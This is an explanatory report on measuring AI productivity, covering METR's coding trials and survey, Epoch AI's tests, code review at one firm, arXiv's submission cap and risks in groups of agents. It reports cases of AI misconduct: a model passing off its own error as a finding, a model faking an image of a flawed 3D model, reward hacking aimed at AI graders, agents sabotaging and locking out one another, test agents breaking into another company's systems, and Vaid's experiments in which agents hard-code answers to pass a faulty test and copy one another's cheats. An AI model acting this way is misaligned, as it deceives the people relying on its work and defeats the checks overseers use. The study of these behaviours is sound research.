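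Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or submitted changes and found increases of 14% to 51%. AI can raise those counts without getting more done, for instance by writing longer code. Becker and colleagues avoided this by having the programmers define each job before the coin flip, and then measuring time:

change in time = (average time with access to AI ÷ average time without it) − 1

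A negative number is a saving.

| Estimate | Change in time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast before starting | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate after finishing | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

For a job that takes two hours without AI, the programmers believed AI had cut the time to about 1 hour 36 minutes. The measured result implies that AI increased it to about 2 hours 23 minutes.

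The outside experts had detailed information about the study, including the projects and the share of programmers who had used AI tools before. They also had some reason to be careful, because Becker and colleagues offered to pay them $50 × (1 − error²) for guessing the ratio of time without AI to time with it. The economists' average forecast corresponds to a ratio of 1.64 and the result to 0.84, so an economist who gave the average forecast would have earned about $18.

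### Why the programmers were slower

To find out where the time went, Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, 29% of the total time worked. With AI, programmers spent less time writing code and searching for information. They spent more time writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and doing nothing.

The researchers examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it where it did not help. They knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. The projects were large and complex. The AI's code was often not good enough to use. A good change depended on knowledge of the project that nobody had written down. The slowdown was smaller on jobs less familiar to the programmer, which fits the second explanation.

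Becker and colleagues found evidence against six other possible explanations, including that programmers had used outdated models, broken the rules or abandoned jobs. Evidence on the remaining nine was mixed or missing. One of the main disputes afterwards was whether the programmers had had enough practice with Cursor, since only 44% of them had used it before. They showed no clear improvement as they gained experience with it during the study, though they might have in a longer one. The experts knew that many of the programmers were new to the tool, so if inexperience did cause the slowdown, the experts underestimated its effect.

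Oddly, the programmers kept using the AI while it slowed them down, even though they were free to ignore it. They may have found the work more pleasant that way. They also believed they were saving time, and they couldn't learn otherwise from ordinary experience because nobody saw the same job done with and without the AI. A clerk who approves the refund agent's drafts also can't tell from experience whether the agent saves time.

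The programmers lost less time with AI on the jobs where they had expected it to save the most. Their forecasts were therefore somewhat useful for choosing which jobs to use AI for, although they were wrong about whether it saved time overall.

The 19% figure comes from tools that are now long out of date, used on work that suited them badly. Becker and colleagues wrote that their results did not show that AI was useless in other settings, and that future models might well speed up programmers in the same setting. The gap between what people believed and what the researchers measured is the more lasting result.

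### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed the result. It covered 57 programmers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers came from the first trial, and the other 47 worked on a wider range of projects, including some smaller and newer ones. METR again randomly chose which tasks they could do with AI.

METR (2026) published the results in February with a warning that they were unreliable. The returning programmers' jobs took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers' jobs took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR calls these figures speedups of "-18%" and "-4%", where the minus sign means less time. Both intervals include zero, unlike the first trial's,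 which ran from 2% to 39% more time.

The trial was hard to run because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some would not take part if they had to do half their work without it. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR they had left some jobs out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One programmer admitted avoiding jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

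Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that each take ten hours by hand. AI would save 5% of the time on six and 80% on the other four, so the average saving is 35%. If the programmer submits only the first six, the trial will measure a saving of 5%. Flipping a coin for each job can't correct this, because it balances only the jobs programmers submit. The most enthusiastic programmers are missing from the trial for the same reason.

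METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so some people probably declined to take part for reasons unrelated to AI. Some programmers were less likely to finish a job if the coin flip had ruled out AI, and one finished none of those jobs. People who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to say how long a job had taken. METR thinks AI probably saved these programmers at least as much time as its estimates suggest. It also thinks AI sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it describes its data as "only very weak evidence" for how much more.

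### When the comparison group disappears

METR's second trial ran into a problem that any institution can expect once its staff rely on an AI agent. They become unwilling, and eventually unable, to work without it, which leaves no work done without the agent to compare against. This makes the benefit harder to measure, even though it may be larger than ever.

In the refund agent's first month, the shop can randomly assign each complaint to the agent or a clerk, and the comparison is fair because both routes work. If the shop waited until the agent was embedded, it would be comparing the agent with a few out-of-practice clerks, which would make the agent look better than it should. But the missing jobs in METR's trial probably made AI look worse, so an institution that measures late can't assume it knows the direction of its error.

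This complicates Collingridge's account, in which people learn more about a technology's consequences as it spreads. The shop learns more about some things, such as how often the agent pays the wrong amount. But it learns less and less about how the same complaints would have gone without the agent, and the benefits and harms depend on that comparison.

Trials also get more expensive as AI improves. METR pays programmers by the hour, so at $50 an hour, a job that takes two hours with AI and 20 without costs $100 with AI and $1,000 without. METR is considering several alternatives. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to give up AI for a while. If METR set the jobs itself, programmers couldn't hold any back, but the work would be less realistic. METR could also flip the coin once for each programmer, who would then do either all jobs with AI or none. Programmers would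 have less reason to hold back particular jobs, but more people would refuse to join, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect. Public records are plentiful, and METR cites an estimate that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote about 4% of the changes on the code-sharing site GitHub. But such figures measure how much people use a tool, not how much time it saves.

The shop could protect itself by keeping a comparison group from the start. If it sent a random 5% of its 300 daily complaints to clerks, it would have about 5,500 comparison cases a year, and the clerks would stay in practice. But about 15 customers a day would wait longer for their refunds, which would become harder to justify as the agent improved.

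### Asking people how much AI helps

A survey needs no comparison group, because each person estimates what would have happened without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. It asked them separately how much faster AI makes their tasks (speed) and how much more useful work they produce with it (value).

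In a 40-hour week, a researcher using AI might spend 30 hours on analysis that would otherwise take 45 hours, and 10 hours on interactive charts that would otherwise take 75 hours. The researcher did 120 hours of work in 40, which is 3 times as fast. But without AI, nobody would have thought the charts worth 75 hours. If they are worth as much as five hours of analysis, the researcher produced 50 hours' worth of value instead of 40, or 1.25 times as much. METR expects speed to overstate value because people do more of the tasks that AI has made quick.

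The median answer was a factor of 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for value, depending on how METR worded the question. On one value question, people put the factor at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027.

A factor of 3 means 67% less time, far more than the largest saving in either of the follow-up trial's intervals, which was 38%. The survey could still be right, because its respondents were different people using later tools, and the trial probably missed the jobs where AI helped most. In the first trial, programmers' estimates were too favourable to AI by about 40 percentage points. That trial is the only study METR knows of that compared estimates with measured times for the same people and the same measure.

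METR found other reasons for caution. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans towards thinking that knowing about the earlier mistake made their answers more accurate, though they may have overcorrected. It also looked closely at seven people who had reported gains in value of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. A third did seem to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value.

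Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so those who did may be unusual. METR removed 10 respondents whose answers were badly inconsistent, but consistent answers can still be wrong. The forecast of 2.5 for 2027 has the same weakness. METR would like to ask the same people again, but that would check the forecast against another of their own estimates.

The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because the answers varied widely and it had to estimate the salaries. It suggests that a future survey take AI away from some respondents for a month, so that their answers have real consequences. It mainly advises companies to define the question carefully and to ask managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gains with less bias than the people using the tools.

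### Epoch AI's test on its own work

METR measured how much AI helps a person do their work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could do its employees' jobs alone. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, which Epoch published in October. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model received about the same background information as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt at each task with no human help.

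Epoch scored each model's work by the share of Epoch's requirements for an employee that it met. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They were also close on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, with 169 for Astra and 166 for Fable.

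Epoch repeated the test with newer models in November. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 again had almost the same index score, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Astra averaged 65% at Epoch's own work and Fable 82%. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch expects a contractor to. The index was a fairly good guide to how the two leaders compared at Epoch's work in October, but a very poor one in November.

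Part of the 17-point gap may be due to chance. The October round consisted of one attempt at each of 11 tasks, so a model that scored 20% instead of 80% on a single task would lose more than five points from its average. The Princeton study of reliability found that repeated attempts at the same task often end differently.

A single index score also hides differences between models with similar totals. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the earlier Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software version, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. An institution that needs software repaired would learn more from the software scores than from the total.

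The two newest models ranked in the opposite order on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional assignments that take several steps. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra for office work on the day Hong's report came out, with a score 5.5 points above Fable 5.2's. The comparison was slightly uneven, because Fable's score covered only 113 of the 122 tasks. Astra's estimated cost per task was about 5% of Fable's, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI also reported that Astra passed a set of legal assignments at more than twice Fable's rate. Both rankings can be right, since a law firm and a research group need different things. Epoch could not have used either the index or Agents' Last Exam to decide which model to choose.

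### What benchmarks leave out

Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores overstate how useful AI is. Researchers often design benchmarks to compare new models with older ones rather than with people. They tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade, and AI companies sometimes train models for the benchmarks. Real work also requires employees to find the relevant information, work out what a request requires, and notice when a result makes no sense.

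In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a small pilot on other AI models. It capped their output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. Instead of correcting the limit, it reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 was given many examples and asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, but it put so much information into one chart that it was hard to read. In November, Hong found that models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

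Grading such work is also difficult to automate. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video, relies on human graders, who compare each result with a paid professional's work. The best available agent did at least as well as the professional on 2.5% of projects at the benchmark's release and 15.8% by mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. When the center's researchers tried AI judges instead, the judges gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high, The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports. The judges ranked the models correctly. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a flawed 3D model, and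 a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model in the right software.

Reward hacking can also make benchmark scores misleading. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator thezvi suspects something like this of GPT-6.2 Astra. He thinks the model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly. This is one person's impression, but it would help explain why Astra did worse when people at Epoch graded its work by hand.

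Meeting 65% of the requirements does not mean that AI has done 65% of the job, either. Hong and colleagues point out that models may meet the easy requirements and miss the hard ones, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these results if an employee had submitted it. Whether a flawed draft still saves time depends on the work that remains:

time saved = time to do the job by hand − (time to check the draft + time to repair it)

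Suppose an employee needs ten hours to write a report, or three hours to check an AI's draft of it. If repairing the draft takes four hours, using it saves three. If repairs take eight hours, because the experiment behind the report has to be run again, using the draft takes an hour longer than writing the report. A model can therefore fail Epoch's standard on every task and still be worth using, or meet most of the requirements and waste the employee's time. In METR's first trial, checking and repairing the AI's code was part of the reason the programmers were slower.

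An average score also leaves out tasks that AI has already taken over. Epoch removed basic chart-making from its October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The remaining tasks are the ones AI still can't do well enough, so the average can stay level while AI does more of the job. Measuring how much time automated charts save Epoch will require a record of how long its staff used to take to make them.

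## Software firms and arXiv after AI raised output

Even an accurate measure of how much time AI saves on one task doesn't show how much more an institution will get done. Suppose a software team spends 100 hours on each version it releases to customers. Writing the code takes 30 hours. Deciding what to build, reviewing and testing the code, and preparing the launch take the other 70. If AI makes writing the code three times as fast, the 30 hours become 10 and each version takes 80 hours. The team can then produce five versions in the 400 hours it used to need for four, a 25% increase.

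In general, if a task takes a share f of the time and becomes s times as fast, then

new output ÷ old output = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the release would still take 70 hours and output would rise by only 43%.

The calculation assumes that the team can spend the saved hours on the other work. If different people review the code and they are already busy, the extra code waits for review and the team releases no more than before. The calculation also assumes that the other work still takes 70 hours. If the team also cuts ten hours of review, output rises by 43% instead of 25%, but some faults that a reviewer would have caught reach customers. Even a manager who knows exactly how fast AI writes code therefore can't predict output without predicting how the firm will handle review.

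### A firm that ordered a doubling

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a company that sells customer-support software emailed its engineers a target of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months. Productivity was measured as merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies the unnamed company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company placed no limit on its engineers' use of AI tools.

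The company reached its target in about ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the company's own measure rose slightly more, to 2.31 times its earlier level.

To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly total before and after the developer first used an AI tool. They then compared that change with the change among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, a rise of 30%, while those coworkers' totals rise by 10%, the estimated effect of AI is 1.3 ÷ 1.1 = 1.18, or a rise of 18%.

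By this method, developers produced about 12% more when they started using AI, and their output kept growing as they used it more. By April 2026 the estimated gain was 46%. The doubling also includes a company-wide rise that the method can't attribute to AI. Two stricter versions, which compare each developer only with people who had not yet started using AI, give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these versions understate a gain that grows over time. But developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, and productive developers may use them more, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

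A target based on a count encourages people to raise the count without doing more work, for instance by splitting one change into three. This doesn't seem to have happened much, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain in output. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in projects begun since 2022 and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones, which fits METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down on large, mature projects. None of these checks measures the value of the extra code.

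The target said nothing about review, and review changed a great deal:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests labelled as AI-written | Almost none | About 90% |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved twice as many as before without commenting. Pull requests written by AI also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging.

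The company cleared its review queue mainly by sending less work to human reviewers. The slowest tenth of pull requests that received a written human comment took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, up from about 63 before the surge. In the release calculation, the company got around the limit on output by cutting the hours of human review.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The evidence against slow damage is weaker, because someone has to notice a fault before undoing the change, and fewer people were reading the code closely. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than total pull requests, but the records don't show whether the bugs were old or new. Automated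 reviewers may catch many of the faults that people used to find, though researchers have only begun to test these tools.

The company's spending on Claude Code, its main AI tool, also rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

He and colleagues studied one enthusiastic company with generous budgets, and they describe their estimates as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Review also became thinner at other organisations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers, and finds that human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines over time on every kind of pull request. People also reviewed a smaller share of the AI-written pull requests than of the human-written ones, with a median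 gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap vanished when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very prolific contributors may account for it.

### From code to software that people use

Pull requests are an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the gains beyond them, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They distinguish three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work on a task independently and return a finished pull request.

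Choosing a comparison group was difficult, because a developer who shows no sign of AI use on GitHub may be using it privately. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same calendar week one year earlier, when AI use was less common. A comparison across years could mistake some other change for the effect of AI, so they also ran the method on coding tools that don't use AI, as a check. The figures below combine the effects of all three generations of tools, where 1 would mean no change:

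| Stage | Output after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Someone who knew only that commits had risen by 180% might have predicted nearly three times as many releases. Releases rose by 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. If the earlier stage's output grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, then

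gain at the next stage = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more code can make up for a shortage of human effort, and at σ = 0 it can't do so at all. Their estimate of σ is 0.25, so ρ = −3. If θ is one half, tripling the code raises the next stage's output by 24%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. With σ close to 1, tripling the code would raise that output by 73%.

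The model holds human effort fixed at the later stages, which Demirer and colleagues call a significant simplification because developers will move their time to the stages that are short of it. The pattern could also have other explanations. AI tends to write longer code, so part of the drop from 17.3 to 2.8 may reflect extra code that added no value. Each release may also contain more improvements than before, in which case a 30% rise in releases understates the benefit.

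Demirer and colleagues tracked new applications and their use in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new applications has risen since mid-2025 in three of the marketplaces and changed little in the fourth. But total use of new applications in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of them failed to attract even a modest number of users. The extra applications may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

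Demirer and colleagues could judge an application's quality only indirectly, by how much people used it. Their data also leaves out much of the software that companies build for their own use or sell to other businesses. The company that ordered a doubling sells software to other businesses, so neither study shows whether its customers got twice as much, 30% more or no noticeable gain.

### arXiv's limit on submissions

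Scientific publishing has a similar bottleneck. Researchers post papers on arXiv, an online archive founded in 1991, before formal peer review. Volunteer moderators quickly check each paper to keep out work that doesn't belong. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) puts their number at between 150 and 300.

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, which is growth of about 9.6% a year. A forecaster who extended that trend would have expected about 24,700 in September 2026. The actual number was 40,363, or 63% more. If the volunteers had shared the papers equally, each would have had between about 135 and 270 to check that month. The submissions also produced almost 9,000 requests for help from arXiv's staff and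 moderators.

More papers can mean more science, and Boboris accepts that AI makes parts of research faster and easier. arXiv allows authors to use AI, but The Insider (2026) reports that its moderators increasingly see thin papers, single studies split into several papers, and dense AI-written text. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says a fairly small share of authors submits many poor papers and takes up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time.

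On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited everyone to two submissions per calendar month. Rejected papers count towards the limit because moderators have to look at those too. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv works out better practices and improves its moderation tools. It was one of several responses, including one-year bans, announced in May, for authors whose papers contain unchecked AI-written errors such as references to papers that don't exist.

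The limit applies only to the person who uploads a paper. The day after it took effect, the blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would get around it by having different co-authors upload their papers. In October arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

This total fits telescoper's prediction but doesn't confirm it, because it doesn't show who uploaded what. If 900 people upload one paper each in a month and 20 people upload ten each, the total is 1,100. A limit of two papers per person would reduce it to 940 if the prolific 20 gave up on the rest, but would leave it at 1,100 if their co-authors uploaded the rest for them. The total could also have risen because many more people submitted one paper each, which the limit doesn't prevent.

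The record also doesn't show that the limit failed. October is a day longer than September, and submissions per day rose by only about 1%. They might have risen much faster without the limit, but nobody can observe what would have happened. One month is also a short trial. The limit was meant to relieve moderators, and the number of support requests and the share of thin papers would measure that better than total submissions.

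The limit hurts honest authors. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has restricted the flow of science to what its volunteers have time to handle, when a researcher with AI tools may now get from a question to a result in days. The objection is strongest for people who work alone, since they have no co-author to upload a third good paper. But arXiv can't exempt good papers unless someone first checks which ones are good, and it doesn't have enough volunteer time for that checking.

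A forecast of arXiv submissions made in September from the growth of AI-written papers would have assumed the rules of the time. Nobody could have more than three papers under review at once, and moderators held back only unusually prolific submitters. Since October, a forecaster has also had to predict how long the monthly limit will last and how authors will adapt to it. Past figures have also become harder to use, because if collaborators take turns uploading, the number of papers per submitter will fall even if nobody writes less. The same could happen at an online shop. Suppose its refund agent pays within a minute, customers claim more often because claiming is easy, and the shop responds by limiting each customer to three claims a year. Tests of the agent on old complaints would not predict the extra claims or the new rule.

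### Losing a supplier's model

A company that has rebuilt its work around AI also depends on its supplier and on the supplier's government. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the controls had been lifted and that it would begin restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026).

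There is little public evidence of how customers coped. Feedbagel, a news-feed site, summarises a report about Sean McDonnell, a British business owner who lost access to Fable 5 in the middle of a project and had a backup plan.

The episode was a mild test of dependence because Fable 5 had launched only three days earlier, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*. Hardly anyone could have built it into their work by then, and customers could return to the models they had used the week before. A company where AI writes 90% of the pull requests and reviews most of them would have far more to lose if all its models disappeared at once. Even switching suppliers takes preparation. Forrester's *Total Recall* warns that models behave differently, so swapping one for another requires changes to the systems built around them.

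## Agents that learn to cheat from one another

A company where AI writes and reviews most of the code runs many agents at once, and they read one another's work, but AI developers mostly test agents one at a time. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson found almost no tests of groups of agents in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. As of August 2026, the exceptions were some basic tests in the card for Claude Opus 5 and a version of the simulated vending business in which agents compete.

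A single agent's score can be a poor guide to a group's. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as which candidate to hire. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents, who had the same facts between them, voted for the right option about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17–36% of the time.

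Groups can also find things that separate agents miss. Anthropic had 45 copies of Mythos Preview look for security flaws in 15 software projects and let them talk on a shared forum. They found 266 flaws, while copies working separately found 21. This comparison favors the group, which used about four times as much computation and could search anywhere, while the separate agents had to search the core code. In that code, the two approaches used about the same amount of computation per flaw. But they found only 12 of the same flaws, so a company that used both methods would find more than with either alone.

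An emergent risk appears only at a larger scale, in a new setting or through interaction, and does not show up in tests of the parts. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) states that "a system of safe agents is not necessarily a safe system of agents". *EAIR* (2026), a paper on groups of agents inside companies, cites a study of fifteen such risks, including collusion and undue deference to authority. Safeguards on individual agents did not prevent these risks.

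### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of such failures after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and published it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He calls a system complex if its parts can interact in ways that no designer expected and no operator can follow, and tightly coupled if a failure in one part quickly sets off failures in others. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he defines a normal accident as one in which everyone tries very hard to play safe, but two or more failures interact unexpectedly and cascade through the system.

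Suppose the clothing shop has one agent that sets prices and another that refunds the difference when a customer's purchase gets cheaper. A warehouse scanner counts a batch of returned coats twice, so the pricing agent sees a surplus and halves the price. Meanwhile, a software update has removed the cap on price refunds, so the refund agent pays the difference to everyone who bought a coat that month. Either fault alone would cost the shop little. Tests of each agent would find nothing wrong, since both followed their instructions.

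An experiment by Anthropic comes close to this. The researchers told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and didn't tell them about one another. With every model tested, the agents soon mistook one another's work for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it, and in many runs one agent locked the others out. Newer models often recovered, and 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Each instruction was ordinary, and two managers in the same company could easily give such instructions without knowing that they conflict.

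Perrow's theory of normal accidents fits cheating less well. He did not count Chernobyl or Fukushima as normal accidents because managers there had not tried to play safe, and an agent that breaks a rule on purpose isn't playing safe either. When a cheat spreads, the same failure happens many times, whereas Perrow's theory is about different failures combining. Only the idea of tight coupling applies easily to cheating. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that anyone applying the theory to an AI deployment has to describe the actual interactions, not just use the label.

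The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies the term "normal accident" to a July 2026 incident in which test agents at OpenAI acted together and broke into another company's systems. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) ranks the incident among the most consequential shocks in the history of AI. The commentary's author thinks society can choose to accept the harm from such accidents and learn from them. Perrow thought that a system prone to normal accidents should perhaps not exist if its accidents could be catastrophic.

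For other systems he recommended modules, separate units built so that a failure in one doesn't spread to the others. The shop could forbid its agents to read one another's decisions, but it would then lose whatever they learn from one another, which is often the reason for running them as a group.

### One faulty test

Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, measured how cheating passes between agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026). Vaid preregistered all 17 experiments.

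Every agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong. Suppose the program has to add two numbers, and the tests expect 5 for 2 + 3, 11 for 4 + 7 and 9 for 4 + 4. Correct code fails the last test. An honest agent submits the correct code anyway, or writes ABORT and reports the faulty test. A cheating agent breaks the instructions by adding a line that returns 9 whenever both numbers are 4.

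Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams of 4 or 16 could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work.

In the opening round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to copy, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests. Of the 68 agents that read this sentence while working alone, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and instructions without the sentence. A manager could easily write something similar, such as "the system approves refunds under £50 automatically",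 and see it as background.

The study's total of 20,111 agents counts each agent once per round, and about 80% were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The five other commercial models differed widely. With one accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view. A buyer therefore can't assume that the 94% result for Luna holds for another model. The order of the models may not be stable either, since Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

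### Imitation and shared causes

Agents can all fail in the same way without influencing one another. When Anthropic started 30 copies of a model at the same moment on a shared programming project, 18 of them gave their separate version of the code the same name. Thirty copies that meet the same faulty test might likewise all cheat independently, so a high rate of cheating in a group doesn't show that cheating spread from one agent to another.

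Vaid separated the two by controlling what each agent saw. In several experiments he placed a real cheater's code in the record and changed one feature at a time, such as the label on it. The agents being compared ran on the same model and got the same problems and the same rule against cheating. These shared causes affected them equally, so a difference in cheating had to come from the record.

Shared causes alone led to a lot of cheating. In one experiment, Luna cheated 44% of the time when the record contained no accepted cheat, 96% with one and 100% with three. Single agents that had read the sentence about acceptance also cheated about 44% of the time. Seeing a cheat made cheating much more likely, but agents on this model were already inclined to cheat when told how the check worked.

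In another experiment, agents copied a cheat in 84 of 84 cases when the record attributed it to a teammate, and in 72 of 84 when the record attributed it to their own earlier attempt. Most of the effect therefore didn't depend on a teammate having cheated.

The networks of 256 agents give weaker evidence of imitation. Each agent worked on one problem for several rounds and saw the latest code of six neighbours, without any labels. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

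Part of the gap between 44% and 2% may come from discouragement, however, because agents were not randomly assigned to cheating neighbours. Agents in later rounds had more cheating neighbours and had probably also watched more honest code fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when the record was empty. The task mattered even more, since all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on a second problem.

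### What rejecting a cheat changed

Vaid had predicted that the label would drive copying. Agents did copy an accepted cheat far more often than a rejected one, but most of them copied it even when the record marked it as rejected. These figures for Luna come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
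| An accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat without a label | 64% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had read and almost always rejected | 34% |
| A cheat without a label, and a teammate's warning | 20% |
| An accepted cheat, and the same warning | 82% |

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record used the trick themselves. Vaid offers two explanations for why cheating spreads. First, agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and those that copied one often cited its acceptance in their reasoning. Second, a cheat shows agents a method that works when every honest solution has failed. Rejecting a cheat removes the permission, but other agents can still see the method. If the shop lets its agents read a file of forbidden refund shortcuts, they may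 learn the shortcuts from it.

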